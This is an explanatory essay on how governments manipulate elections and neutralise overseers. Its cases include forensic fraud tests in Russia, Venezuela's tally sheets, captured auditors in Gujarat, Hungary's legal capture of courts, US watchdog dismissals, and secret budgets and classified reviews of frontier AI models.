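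Simpser argues in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* that many rulers rig elections they would have won anyway, and cheat by wide margins, because an overwhelming victory makes them look strong. Officials, business owners and potential rivals are less likely to resist a president who has just won 85 percent of the vote than one who won 55 percent. If Simpser is right, a huge margin is poor evidence that a ruler is popular, and even popular rulers may cheat.

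### Manipulation before the vote

Before anyone votes, a government can ban or jail candidates, add false names to the voter register or flood social media with fake supporters. In Russia's local elections of September 2025, United Russia's candidates won about 80 percent of some 45,000 seats. Smolakova says in *Political Fixers* that such a lopsided win was possible only because real rivals were absent, although she also describes coercion and outright fraud.

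Statistical tests for fraud use only the reported results, so an election will pass them if a commission bans the strongest candidate and then counts every ballot honestly. Observers who arrive months early can record the ban, but those who come only for polling day mostly see the voting. They may also miss officials changing the totals after the ballot boxes leave the polling station.

### Testing turnout against the winner's share

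Stuffing a ballot box, meaning adding false ballots to it, raises both turnout and the winner's share. Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 500 vote, 200 of them for the ruling party:

| What officials do | Turnout | Ruling party's share |
|---|---|---|
| Count honestly | 50% | 40% |
| Add 200 ballots for the ruling party | 70% | 57% |
| Add 400 ballots for the ruling party | 90% | 67% |
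| Switch 200 opposition votes to the ruling party | 50% | 80% |

On a chart of turnout against the winner's vote share, polling stations with honest counts usually form one cluster. Stations with stuffed ballot boxes form a tail that stretches towards 100% turnout and 100% support for the winner.

Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, turned this picture into a measurement:

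1. They found the most common turnout and winner's share in the official results. They estimated how much honest results vary from the spread below those peaks, since stuffing pushes results upwards.
2. They simulated an honest election using the real number of registered voters in each electoral unit, and drew its turnout and winner's share from bell curves.
3. They added fraud to the simulation. In some units they gave the winner a portion of the non-voters and opposition votes, and in others nearly all of them.
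4. They tried every combination of the two kinds of fraud, in steps of 1 percent of units, and kept the one that best matched the official results.

The model fit Russia's 2011 parliamentary election best with partial fraud in 64 percent of units and near-total fraud in about 3 percent. For Uganda the figures were 49 percent and 1 percent, and for nine other countries they were at or near zero. The exact percentages depend on the model's assumption that honest results follow bell curves, but some of the raw data are hard to explain without fraud. In Russia's 2011 election, United Russia won every vote in about 3,000 units with close to full turnout.

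Honest elections can also produce odd shapes. Canada's results form two clusters because the winning Conservatives took 16.5 percent in Quebec and more than 40 percent in most other provinces. In Finland, the winning party did unusually well around Helsinki, which stretched the cluster. Klimek and colleagues still estimated almost no fraud in either country. A party that is good at getting its supporters to vote can produce a milder version of the tail, so the tail alone is weaker evidence than thousands of stations reporting 100 percent.

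### Why honest results don't pile up at 80 percent

If a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, each with an 80 percent chance of voting, the most likely turnout is 800, but the chance of getting exactly 800 is only about 3 percent. Turnouts of 799 and 801 are almost as likely, and about a third of the time turnout will differ from 800 by more than 12 votes. Other stations have other underlying rates, such as 77.3 or 84.6 percent, and their results scatter in the same way. Across tens of thousands of stations with honest counts, turnouts of 79.9, 80.0 and 80.1 percent should therefore be about equally common, and the same is true around 85 percent.

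An official who wants to report 80 percent turnout has to calculate the ballot count from that percentage. With 974 registered voters, the count would be 779, which looks ordinary. A tired clerk who rounded the count to 780 would instead produce a turnout of 80.08 percent.

In *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) counted the polling stations in seven Russian elections between 2000 and 2012 where turnout or the winner's share fell within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. Each figure should fall in that range by chance about one time in ten, so about 19 percent of stations (1 − 0.9²) should have at least one such figure. The rate can differ at small stations, so the researchers simulated each election 10,000 times using the real station sizes.

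The results for 2000 and 2003 looked normal. From 2004 on, every election had more polling stations reporting whole-number percentages than any of its 10,000 simulations. The excess was usually about 1,000 stations and reached almost 2,000 in 2008. It appeared at percentages above about 70 and was largest at multiples of five. There was no such excess at half percentages, or in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland.

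Russian polling stations report counts, not percentages, so innocent rounding can't easily explain the spikes at round percentages. When Kobak and colleagues removed every station with a round count, most of the excess remained. The spikes came mainly from 15 regions with about 30 percent of the voters, and the researchers suspect that regional officials encouraged or directed the falsification. This fits Simpser's theory, because an official who wants to show loyalty to a superior would choose a figure the superior will notice.

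The test is therefore unlikely to raise a false alarm, but it can easily miss fraud. It also can't measure how many votes were false, since some ballots at a dishonest station are real. Officials could pass it by inventing a turnout such as 83.7 percent instead of a round number, yet Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that the spikes in the 2024 presidential election were visible to the naked eye. Perhaps the officials cared more about impressing their superiors than about hiding the fraud.

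### How many votes were false?

The physicist Sergey Shpilkin, one of Kobak's co-authors, estimates false votes by assuming that ordinary-looking polling stations are honest. Suppose the ruling party gets 35 votes at those stations for every 65 that go to everyone else. If a station with very high turnout reports 300 votes for other parties, the ruling party should have about 160 at the same ratio. If it is credited with 600, Shpilkin would count about 440 of them as anomalous.

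*Statistical estimates of vote counting fraud in Russian federal elections* (Shpilkin) uses this method to estimate that United Russia received 12.6 million false votes in 2016. Shpilkin's estimate for 2021 was about 13.8 million, which implied real support of 31 to 33 percent instead of the official 49.82 percent (Free Russia Foundation, 2026). *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* (Khairutdinov, 2026) reports that as many as 18 million of the party's 30 million paper votes in 2026 may be false. Other estimates for 2026 are as low as 9 million, partly because analysts were working with incomplete results.

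These figures could be too high if villages that really support the government also have higher turnout, or too low if officials also falsified results at stations that look normal. The method requires a cluster of plausible stations as a baseline, and Meduza found that this cluster had disappeared in 2024. It reappeared in 2026 but was smaller and thinner than in 2021.

Switching votes from one party to another is harder to detect this way, because turnout doesn't change. In *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, Shukshin (2026) examined 73 changes to Moscow's published results in 2026 and found that all of them switched votes. Some of the falsification helped a small nationalist party, A Just Russia, which he takes as a sign that the Kremlin wanted to preserve the whole political landscape. Online voting is even harder to check. If the authorities publish one total for a million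 online votes, analysts have no individual polling stations to compare.

Evidence from outside the official results can show whether statistical anomalies reflect real fraud. For the 2021 election, journalists at Meduza used AI to count voters in leaked video from 3,505 polling stations. They found fewer than 2 million where officials had recorded 3.2 million, as The Moscow Times reported in *Leaked Archive Indicates Large Scale Election Fraud*. If the rest of the country was similar, about 17 million ballots were false. The software may have missed some people, and the stations may not have been typical, but the total is broadly in line with Shpilkin's estimate, which used a different method.

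A much smaller study, *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024), covered nine polling stations in a town near Moscow. It compared suspicious runs of votes in the count with physical signs that someone had swapped ballots overnight, such as two security bags with the same serial number. The two kinds of evidence agreed at eight stations, seven fraudulent and one honest. At the ninth, the statistics indicated fraud but the physical evidence was insufficient.

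### Observers can move fraud elsewhere

Fraud sometimes stops when an observer appears, but it may only have moved elsewhere. Ichino and Schündeln tested this in Ghana in 2008 in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities*. They studied voter registration rather than the count because a party that plans to add false votes needs enough names on the register to cover them. Ghana's electoral commission had expected to register about 800,000 new voters that year but registered nearly 2 million. Some were people replacing lost cards, but the two main parties accused each other of busing in supporters to register illegally.

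The researchers grouped 39 constituencies into threes with similar past results and randomly picked one from each group to receive observers. They then randomly chose about a quarter of the local areas in those 13 constituencies and sent observers there unannounced. Finally, they compared how much the voter register had grown in each area since 2004.

Voter registration grew by about 4.1 percentage points less in constituencies with observers than elsewhere, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. In the areas assigned an observer, growth was a further 3.5 points lower. But each observed area raised growth in areas within five kilometres by about 2.7 points, which suggests that party agents had taken people to register nearby instead.

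The displacement was only partial. The researchers estimate that observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, though some of those registrations may have been legitimate. But when they left neighbouring areas out of the analysis, they found no clear effect of observers. Displacement also makes observers' reports misleading. The stations they visit may be clean because observers were there, so the findings can't be applied to stations without observers.

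EGAP's *Brief 11* describes a later experiment in which researchers assigned 1,000 observers to polling stations in Ghana's 2012 election. Fraud fell at stations with observers, but in party strongholds some of it moved to stations without them.

### Friendly observers

A ruler who has to invite observers can also invite some who will approve of the election. Debre and Morgenbesser study these missions, often called shadow observers, which imitate serious monitoring to make autocratic elections look legitimate. Morgenbesser's *Casting a shadow of doubt on international election monitoring norms* lists Azerbaijan, Russia, Rwanda, Venezuela and Zimbabwe among the countries that have used them.

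A ruler facing a critical report from election observers can benefit from a favourable one by friendly observers, even if few people fully believe it. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) found that conflicting judgements leave people less certain whether there was misconduct and whether observers are reliable.

Observers may be lenient without being paid. IGCC's *Not Free or Credible* argues that African regional organisations rarely condemn leaders who undermine elections gradually, because their member governments value stability for political elites over democracy. The organisations are more likely to condemn a leader who destabilises neighbouring countries or rigs an election incompetently.

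Companies linked to Azerbaijan paid a leading member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which sends election observers. The Council is an intergovernmental human rights organisation, and the Assembly is made up of national politicians. In January 2013 the Assembly voted down a critical report on Azerbaijan's political prisoners by 125 votes to 79. Luca Volontè, the Italian who led its centre-right group, had been receiving the money, which eventually came to more than 2 million euros. He said it was for consultancy, but a Milan court convicted him of bribery in 2021.

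In October 2013 President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan won re-election with about 85 percent of the vote. Observers from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe and the European Parliament praised "a free, fair and transparent electoral process". A larger mission from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which had been in the country for weeks, rated the count bad or very bad at 58 percent of the polling stations where it observed counting. Eduard Lintner, a former German member of the Parliamentary Assembly, brought his own group of observers and declared that the election met German standards. About two weeks later he received 61,000 euros that journalists traced to Azerbaijani money. Lintner said he did not know its original source. In 2025 a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence for bribing elected representatives.

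Courts established that some politicians took money or passed it to others, but not that everyone who praised the election had been paid. Readers can still compare two observer reports by checking how long each mission stayed, how many vote counts it watched and who paid for it.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's government used most of these methods in the presidential election of July 2024. It barred María Corina Machado, the most popular opposition politician, and withdrew its invitation to European Union observers. A little-known retired diplomat, Edmundo González, ran in her place. On election night the electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2 percent. It never published results for individual polling stations, so nobody could run either of the forensic tests.

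The council announced 5,150,092 votes for Maduro, 4,445,978 for González and 462,704 for all other candidates. These are exactly the numbers someone would get by taking 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 percent of the total and rounding to the nearest vote. The chance of this happening in a real count is about one in 100 million. An innocent explanation is that an official had only the total and the rounded percentages and calculated the votes from them. The published counts were therefore probably not real tallies, but the pattern doesn't show who won.

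The opposition had better evidence in the tally sheets that Venezuela's voting machines print when the polls close. Party witnesses are entitled to a copy, and the opposition had organised volunteers across the country to collect, scan and safeguard the sheets. Within days it had published more than 80 percent of them online. They showed González with about 67 percent of the vote and Maduro with about 30.

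Maduro would have lost even if every vote on the missing sheets had been for him. González led by about 4 million votes on the published sheets, and the missing ones would have contained only about 2 million votes in total if they had a similar number of votes each.

The opposition had an interest in the outcome, so its sheets needed independent checking. A panel of United Nations experts examined a sample and found that it had all the security features of the original forms. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the election, also judged the sheets authentic. To forge them, the opposition would have had to produce more than 20,000 machine-specific documents in a few days, knowing that the government could expose the forgery by publishing its own copies. The government called the sheets fake but did not publish its copies, and blamed a cyberattack for the missing results.

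The tally sheets were an independent check because the opposition obtained its copies before the electoral council announced a result. They showed that Maduro had lost, but Venezuela's supreme court, which his allies controlled, certified his victory in August. He began a third term the following January.

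## When do legislatures, auditors and watchdogs oversee in name only?

Legislatures, auditors and watchdogs oversee in name only when the people they watch can choose them, pay them, control what they see and ignore what they find. For example, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that when industrial plants in India hired their own auditors, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. A new system that assigned auditors to plants and checked the auditors' work cut false readings by about 80 percent.

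### Four questions about an overseer

A staged parliament or audit office looks much like a real one from outside, so an observer has to ask how it works:

1. Who appoints the overseers, and who can remove them?
2. Who pays them, and can that person cut the money after a bad report?
3. Who controls their information? Auditors who see only the files a ministry hands them, or who can't see classified ones, will find what the ministry lets them find.
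4. Have they ever stopped something the ruler badly wanted?

Few overseers do well on every question. American presidents, for example, nominate the judges who rule on their orders, but they need the Senate's approval and can't dismiss the judges afterwards. It is more worrying if one person controls an overseer's appointments, money and information.

A court that never blocks the president may be either respected or afraid, so the last answer is best read alongside those about appointments, money and information. If the president can't dismiss the judges, cut their budget or hide documents from them, the court may well have had no reason to intervene because the president is staying within the law. If the president can do all of these things, the judges are probably afraid to intervene.

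### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Among plants that reported what they paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

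Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price the two agreed | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees on average |
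| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated 20 percent of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
| Readings falsely within the limit | About 29 percent | About 5 percent |

To measure false reporting, the researchers sent engineers unannounced to plants in both groups to repeat the auditors' measurements. Auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for soot and dust from boilers, with 73 percent just below it. The engineers found 59 percent of the plants over the limit. They also found some plants far cleaner than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring.

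Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. The problem was therefore mostly the auditors' incentives rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

Average pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the research centre J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air. It came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme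 readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus probably helped. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39 percent of plants just below the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found only 14 percent in that range.

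In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the assignments. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*.

The reform worked in Gujarat because a regulator with power over the plants wanted accurate reports. A ruler who controls the regulator could rig or cancel the random assignment of auditors. The experiment is good evidence that overseers favour whoever hires them, but it doesn't show how to make them independent of someone who also writes the rules.

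### Parliaments that never vote no

China's National People's Congress is formally the country's highest authority and can amend the constitution or remove the president, but the full congress has never rejected a law, budget or report that the leadership put before it. In 2018 it voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit on presidential terms. One of its largest protests came in 1992, when about a third of the deputies failed to support the Three Gorges Dam, which the government still built.

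China's National People's Congress is poorly placed to oversee the government. The Communist Party vets the candidates, and lower congresses elect most of the deputies. Deputies receive no salary for the role, and many earn their living from the government or party they are supposed to supervise. The full congress usually meets for only a week or two each year, which leaves little time to examine a national budget.

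Unanimous votes alone would not prove that the congress is powerless. Tony Blair's government in Britain went more than eight years without losing a vote in the House of Commons, although members of parliament could have brought it down at any time. In November 2005 they rejected its plan to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge.

Rulers also have reasons to want a parliament that does more than approve their decisions. In *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (2008), the political scientist Jennifer Gandhi argues that dictators need cooperation from groups that could otherwise resist them. A legislature gives these groups a place to state their demands and bargain over policy and spoils without appearing to rebel.

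*The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (Truex, 2014) compared companies whose chief executives held seats in China's National People's Congress with similar companies whose executives did not. A seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's yearly return on assets (its profit as a share of everything it owns) and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin. Truex thinks much of the gain came from reputation, because outsiders took the seat as a sign of good connections. His later book, *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), argues that deputies also pass on what citizens want on matters such as health and education, but keep quiet about democratic reform.

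Some disagreement over Chinese laws happens before the legislature votes. In 2005 a law professor at Peking University published an open letter attacking a draft property law as a betrayal of socialism. The leadership kept the draft off the agenda of the National People's Congress in 2006, and the congress passed it in 2007 with about 97 percent in favour. The final vote alone would not reveal this dispute. Disagreements occasionally reach a vote, usually in a smaller body. In 1999 the congress's Standing Committee, which legislates between the yearly meetings, rejected a fuel tax by a single vote, then approved it six months later.

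Gandhi and Truex show that these parliaments are useful, but that doesn't mean they constrain leaders. A president who learns from deputies that farmers are angry is better informed but no less powerful. Bargaining over property law or fuel may limit what the leadership does in those areas. But in 2018, when deputies voted on how long Xi Jinping could stay in office, only two opposed him.

### When every rule is lawful

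China's congress would fail most democratic checklists, but other rulers build systems that pass them. Varol (2015) uses the term "stealth authoritarianism" for the practice of staying in power through the same legal tools that democracies use. A president can sue newspapers for libel, prosecute rivals for tax offences, or ask a friendly court to strike down an inconvenient law. All three also happen in democracies, so an outsider needs to know whom the government targets, how often, and whether it spares its friends.

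In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele studied what happens when a government combines such rules. Her "Frankenstate" joins ordinary parts from different democracies into a system unlike any of theirs. When critics object to one part, the government can name a respectable country that has it. An observer who uses a checklist to examine the rules one at a time will pass them all.

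Her main example is Hungary. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without any other party's help.

| Rule in Hungary | A similar rule elsewhere | Effect in Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of parliament elects constitutional judges | Germany also requires two-thirds, so its parties have to compromise | Fidesz held two-thirds and could choose alone |
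| Ordinary judges retire at 62 instead of 70 | Many countries retire judges in their sixties | About a tenth of the country's judges had to leave at short notice |
| The chief auditor serves 12 years | The American comptroller general serves 15 | A former Fidesz member of parliament took the post in 2010 |

The European Union's highest court ruled against the early retirements in 2012 because they discriminated by age. It had been asked only whether one rule broke one law, not whether Fidesz was taking over the judiciary.

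In October 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay that Orbán wanted. Within weeks parliament took away the court's power to review most tax and budget laws, and it later raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. By 2013 Orbán's party, Fidesz, had chosen most of them. The court's record therefore includes a real defeat for the government, but it came before the government changed the court's powers and membership.

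In December 2017, months before an election, Hungary's State Audit Office penalised Jobbik, then the strongest opposition party in the polls, for allegedly accepting cheap billboard space. Jobbik faced a loss of about 660 million forints, or roughly $2.5 million. A count of sanctions would make the office look like an active watchdog, even though it had penalised the government's rival.

Each part of a Frankenstate may be acceptable on its own, so critics need a clear test for objecting to the whole. Otherwise they could condemn any combination they dislike. Vague complaints about the "spirit" of a constitution don't provide one. A better test is whether the rules together let one party choose, pay and inform the people who are supposed to check it. In Hungary they largely did, and the government could try to refute that claim because it concerns named posts and dates.

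Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election. Courts and auditors had rarely obstructed him for years, but voters could still remove him, so the system was not entirely staged. Losing an election does not remove a ruler's appointees, however. In *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, published by the European Center for Populism Studies, Scheppele says Hungary should reform the Constitutional Court, restore judicial checks and change the election law.

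Checklists could mislead observers again while Hungary's institutions are being repaired. If Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán, replaces judges whom Fidesz chose, an observer counting dismissals will record an attack on the courts. That could prove right, depending on whether his party picks the new judges alone, as Fidesz did, or has to share the choice. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* offers some hope of telling the difference early, because leaders who dismantle constitutions by law often borrow tactics from one another.

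### America's dismissed watchdogs

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, who look for fraud, waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. Eight of them sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Storch v. Hegseth*, they learned they had been fired from a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings.

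Congress had tried to prevent this. Trump had dismissed inspectors general in his first term with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence, so a 2022 law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, as Law & Crime reported. Trump gave Congress neither the notice nor the reasons this time.

The president's defenders answer that the law can't bind him. America First Legal, a conservative group, filed a brief for a former inspector general who sided with the president. The group argues that the Constitution lets presidents remove at will the officials they appoint, and that the few exceptions don't cover inspectors general.

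In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law when he fired eight inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give proper notice and fire them again 30 days later, so losing those 30 days was not an irreparable harm that justified reinstatement. The plaintiffs had also asked for back pay. Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related dismissal. By July 2026 the case had resumed, and she told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial.

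Trump also removed Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines whether intelligence agencies respect Americans' rights. One Republican remained on the five-seat board. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work already approved.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law that created the board doesn't expressly bar the president from firing them. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that a judge still ruled for them in May 2025, because firing members at will conflicts with the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts. The Justice Department replied that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to protect them. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal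 appeals court, suspended the ruling. It thought the government would probably win, since the president can fire officials of this rank at will unless a law clearly provides otherwise.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened the president's position by ruling six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress could not stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so everyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention such a removal power, and that the decision unsettles more than a century of law.

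The majority argues that an official whom the president can't fire uses public power without answering to anyone the public elected. The other side worries that a watchdog whom the president can fire will go easy on the president, as Gujarat's auditors did on the plants that hired them. The majority's argument is strongest for agencies that make rules and bring lawsuits, such as the Federal Trade Commission, and weaker for a body whose main job is to report on the government.

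The court did not settle how far its reasoning reaches. On the same day, it upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, and it left open whether many lower-ranking officials are protected. The privacy board's case was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members. The board might argue that it regulates nobody, but that would not answer the objection that Congress never clearly protected its members.

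The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit presidents by requiring a quorum before an agency acts. That would make sense for an agency that a president wants to use, but it can help a president who wants a watchdog to do nothing. To stop the privacy board from acting, for example, a president only has to fire enough members to leave it without a quorum.

Outsiders can see when a board lacks a quorum, but inspectors general are harder to judge because their offices keep publishing reports under new leaders. Between March and May 2025, Trump nominated replacements at four agencies, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Department of Labor. Congress still sets the offices' budgets, and the law still entitles them to agency records, so the dismissals alone don't prove that Trump has captured them. Better evidence would be whether,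 over the next few years, the offices keep investigating the president's appointees and whether inspectors general who publish damaging findings keep their jobs.

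## How do classified programs and secret budgets hide growing power?

Classified programs and secret budgets hide growing power by leaving overseers in place but preventing them from finding out what the government is doing, checking it or telling anyone else. For example, almost none of the members of the US Congress who voted to fund the atomic bomb knew that the money was for a bomb. In 2026 the US government began reviewing powerful AI models before their release, under rules it refuses to publish.

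Secrecy can cover a necessary weapon or an illegal program, and the two may look the same to outsiders, so secrecy alone does not prove abuse.

### How secrecy blocks oversight

Classification forbids people from sharing certain information with anyone the government has not cleared. In the United States, most of the rules come from a presidential order. They forbid officials to classify a record to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who apply the rules are often the ones who might be embarrassed. Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if an agency refuses, but the act exempts national security secrets. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) said that an agency can withhold whatever meets the order's criteria and is properly classified.

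A government can also inform a few overseers and swear them to silence. American presidents can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress, who usually can't consult their staff or lawyers about what they hear. An alarmed member can complain to hardly anyone except the officials giving the briefing.

If legislators have to vote on a classified program's funding, officials can list it in the budget under another name. The legislature then approves the spending, and the record shows a normal vote.

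Finally, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The refusal is sometimes reasonable, because admitting that a file exists would reveal the secret, but it leaves requesters arguing for the release of a record that may not exist. In one recent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted a Glomar response from the CIA but found that 19 documents the agency had withheld in full were already public. The plaintiff had filed versions of them with the court. The CIA may have been careless, but nobody would have caught this without a judge who could check the documents.

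### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of the Second World War and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. The army hid much of the money in broad budget lines with names such as "Expediting Production".

By early 1944, spending on the atomic bomb was too large to hide without help from Congress. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb, and in June officials told four senators. The leaders agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. The briefings reached seven of the 531 members of Congress, drawn from both parties.

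The Manhattan Project was too large to leave no trace. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman was leading an investigation into wasteful war spending when his staff noticed an enormous plant going up in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman and asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945. That August he announced the bombing of Hiroshima and told the public that the country had spent $2 billion on "the greatest scientific gamble in history".

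This is a poor example of abuse, because the money went where Stimson had told the leaders it would, the war gave a strong reason for silence, and the government itself disclosed the project. But the votes in Congress were no evidence that it was constraining the army. The most useful sign was a building site that Truman's investigators had noticed, and they got no further once Truman decided to trust Stimson.

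### What overseers knew about surveillance after 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without a warrant and to collect records of who contacted whom, including Americans.

Secrecy weakened oversight of the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance program, even though the agency's directors held about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to the vice-president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult anyone who was, and so felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He kept a copy of the letter because he could not show it to anyone. Only the presiding judge of the special court that approves intelligence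 surveillance knew about the program until after *The New York Times* revealed part of it in December 2005. The newspaper had held the story for about a year, partly because the government asked it to.

From 2006 the same court approved the collection of telephone records under a law that let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The law was public, but the government's power came from the court's secret interpretation that nearly everyone's call records could be relevant. Senator Ron Wyden knew the interpretation but could only warn in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned of it. Before that year's vote to renew the law, the Justice Department wrote a classified summary of the program for members of Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House.

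The government also published a count of its applications for business records, which was accurate but gave almost no indication of how many people it was watching. It reported 212 applications in 2012, which looked reassuringly low for a country of more than 300 million people. In June 2013 *The Guardian* published an order for such records, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which required a Verizon company to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day for three months.

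Three months before the leak, Wyden had publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly", and later apologised for a clearly erroneous answer.

While the telephone records program was classified, judges on a secret court repeatedly approved it after hearing only the government's side. Once it was public, other institutions could examine it. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. (Most of the board's members were dismissed in 2025.) In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended the program in its existing form.

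Some overseers knew about the program, and its supporters could argue that they chose not to stop it. But the briefings show only that officials spoke to members of Congress. Rockefeller's letter is better evidence of how much the briefings constrained the program.

### What a secret budget can still reveal

Outsiders can estimate Russia's secret spending by subtracting the published lines of the federal budget from the published total. These estimates put the classified share at about 15 percent before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and at roughly 30 percent in the 2025 budget.

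The subtraction measures how much of the budget outsiders can no longer check. The doubling doesn't show that the government has twice as much unchecked power, because Russia is fighting a large war and most countries hide some details of what they spend on weapons. A rouble in the classified part could buy artillery shells or equipment for the domestic security service, and the subtraction can't show which.

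The United States has published the total of its main intelligence budget since 2007. In 2013 *The Washington Post* obtained the secret breakdown from Edward Snowden and reported that the CIA had asked for $14.7 billion of the $52.6 billion total, far more than outsiders had estimated. When a government publishes only the total, outsiders can see that secret spending is growing but not which agencies are getting the money.

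### America's secret rules for reviewing AI models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of their time. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to do two things:

1. Create a classified process for testing how capable models are at cyber operations, and set the threshold at which one becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
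2. Design a "voluntary framework" under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order makes the tests classified but does not say that the framework is. It also states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* cited unnamed sources and linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally.

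The pause followed other setbacks for the unit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head in April after four days, and that in May the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with three companies. CAISI still published some work. On 23 July, it and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model.

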